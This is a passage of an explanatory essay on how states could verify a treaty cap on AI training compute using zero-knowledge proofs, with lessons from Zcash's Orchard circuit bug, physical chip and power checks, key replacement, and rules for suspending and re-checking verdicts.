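The closest equivalent for a compute cap would be a physical limit on how much computation a state could have done. Suppose an AI chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. A site with 10,000 chips can perform at most 10¹⁹ a second, so it would need at least eleven and a half days to reach the cap of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors who had counted the chips would know this minimum even if the checking code were completely wrong.

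But over a year, the same site could do more than 30 times the computation the cap allows for one run. That could be many lawful runs or one run far over the cap, and counting chips would not show which. To make it impossible to exceed the cap within 90 days, the states would have to limit each site to fewer than 1,300 chips and keep sites from working together on one run. This might be reasonable for a very strict treaty, but it would also restrict lawful work such as running finished models for customers.

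Power meters would narrow the range somewhat. Suppose each chip uses one kilowatt, including cooling, and an efficient training run uses 40% of the chip's maximum speed. A run at the cap then uses about 6.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An inefficient run at the cap, using 20% of maximum speed, needs twice as much, about 13.9 gigawatt-hours. An efficient run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% over the cap, uses 8.3 gigawatt-hours, so its owner could claim it was a smaller, inefficient run. In this example, the meter alone would expose only runs of more than twice the cap, and it might miss even those if the site was also doing other work.

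Zcash's turnstile is much more precise than a power meter because the network records every deposit and withdrawal exactly. It also stops excess coins from leaving, whereas a meter can only reveal a violation after the electricity has been used. By then the state may have copied the finished model to other sites. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep model weights inside the data centre until they had finished the check. States would probably resist this for their most valuable models.

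Physical measurements are still useful when the checking program has a bug, because they share no code with it. If the bug kept the program's total from rising, so that every run passed, inspectors with accurate chip counts and power readings could still notice a violation of five or ten times the cap. These measurements could reveal only large violations, and inspectors would need another way to find undeclared sites.

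### Why everyone must accept a new verifying key

Fixing a bug in a circuit by adding the missing constraint also changes the circuit's verifying key. A verifier that still uses the old key will reject correct proofs from the repaired circuit and continue to accept false proofs made for the old one. So the repair only works if everyone who relies on the proofs switches to the new key.

In the Orchard emergency, the developers froze the pool about 70 hours after the first report. They used a soft fork, an update that makes the network's rules stricter, to reject every payment involving Orchard. About 25 hours later they introduced the repaired circuit through a hard fork, a rule change that older software cannot follow, so operators who had not updated could not stay on the same network. The new software kept the old key but labelled it insecure, and used the new key for Orchard payments after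 the repair.

A treaty would have fewer verifiers to update, but its parties would trust each other less. Each state would need to review the new constraint, build the new circuit and derive its key itself. They would also need to set a date after which nobody could use the old key for a new verdict. Otherwise a cheat could keep making false proofs with the old circuit and claim that the runs had finished before the repair.

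The permanent replacement took much longer than the emergency fix. Asianet Newsable's *Zcash's Ironwood Upgrade Activates Tomorrow After 60-Day 'Wartime Mode' Sprint* reports that 51 developers worked on the wider upgrade for 60 days without a weekend off and merged 1,391 sets of changes. Two rival states that had to agree on each change could easily take longer than developers who all wanted Zcash to survive, although a circuit for a compute cap would be much smaller than Zcash's.

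### Who should be able to suspend verdicts?

If suspending the code required both states' consent, a state that was using a bug to cheat could refuse. If either state could suspend it alone, one could falsely report a bug to block its rival's lawful training. Letting a neutral body decide would reduce both problems, but the body might act slowly, and each state would worry about its rival's influence over the members.

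Blockchain developers have tried to limit how much depends on anyone's judgement. Buterin suggested in slides that the network should automatically switch off a proof system if somebody gets it to accept two conflicting results. His later plan, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik proposes new roadmap for Ethereum to enhance L2 security, finality*, adds a security council that could intervene at once if the proof systems contradicted each other, but could normally change the zero-knowledge system only after a delay.

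In *Protecting ZK-based Rollups against Invalid Proposals that Pass Verification*, Ranellucci and Bai explain how completeness can help reveal a soundness bug. If someone has proved a false result, an honest prover can still prove the true one, and the two proofs contradict each other even though both pass verification.

In a treaty, someone who found a bug could demonstrate it without using anyone's secret records. They could invent records that add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵, sign them with test keys, and produce a valid proof that they pass. Anyone could add up the records and see that the verdict was false. A successful demonstration could suspend the code automatically, with no need to judge the finder's motives. The finder could show it to a neutral body first, so that the rival did not learn how to exploit the bug before the code was suspended.

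This method does not cover every problem. Two states could agree on what the code did but disagree about whether the specification was wrong. Demonstrating an enclave flaw might require special equipment, or the flaw might be known only from a chip maker's warning. For these cases, a treaty could let either state suspend verdicts on its own for a short period, perhaps 14 days, and require the neutral body's approval for any extension.

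### Can the states re-check old verdicts?

An inspected state that had kept its records could prove them again with the repaired circuit, just as it could repeat an enclave check on a repaired server. Ten billion records of 100 bytes each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Zcash's developers could not ask past users to prove their Orchard payments again, because the users were anonymous and many would no longer have had the necessary data.

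As with an enclave, this works only if the flaw does not affect the state's original commitment to its records. The Block reports a similar argument about Sapling, an older private pool in Zcash. In November 2026, the development team Zakura said that an advance in mathematics could one day let attackers forge Sapling's proofs, but that Sapling's cryptographic records of users' funds relied on different mathematics. Developers could therefore replace the proof system and keep the records if they froze the pool before an attack. Negotiators could likewise choose a commitment that does not depend on the treaty's proof system.

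If proving everything again was too expensive, the inspecting state could re-check a random sample of old verdicts. Re-checking a random ten out of 40 would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one false verdict if five of the 40 were false. Re-checking all 40 would be better if possible, because each false verdict could concern a model still in use.

Repeating a check on the same records cannot reveal records that were missing from the start. Repeating the check may also be impossible if the corrected check needs information that nobody recorded, such as which earlier model a developer fine-tuned. A changed specification could turn an old "pass" into a "fail" even though the state had followed the rules at the time. A treaty should distinguish this case from a run that broke the original rule and passed because of a bug.

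### Could a state claim a bug in order to stall?

An inspected state might want a suspension while it trained a model above the cap. On the same assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 chips running efficiently for 60 days could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the cap. An inspecting state might want to delay a rival's model. If the rival needed a valid "pass" before putting a new model into use, a false claim of a bug could hold the model up even if there had been no violation.

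A suspension should therefore not remove the duty to keep records. The inspected state could commit to its chip records every day while the code was out of use, then prove compliance once the states had repaired it. Training could continue in the meantime, and inspectors could take extra chip counts and power readings to look for large violations. A state that wanted to cheat would have to expect a later check on records it could no longer change, although it might hope to leave the treaty first.

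Rules for new models are harder to settle. If the treaty lets states use them before the repaired code has checked them, a violation may do its harm before it is found. If the treaty makes states wait, a state could hold back a rival by falsely claiming to have found a bug. Negotiators could deter some false claims by making the state that requests a suspension wait as well, but this would do little to deter a state with no new model ready.

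A state can also stall a repair by repeatedly asking for more time to review the new circuit. The treaty could set a deadline for objections and require each one to name a specific constraint or show a failing example. The deadline should be longer for a large change than for one added constraint, because forcing a state to accept code it has not had time to check could put another bug into use.
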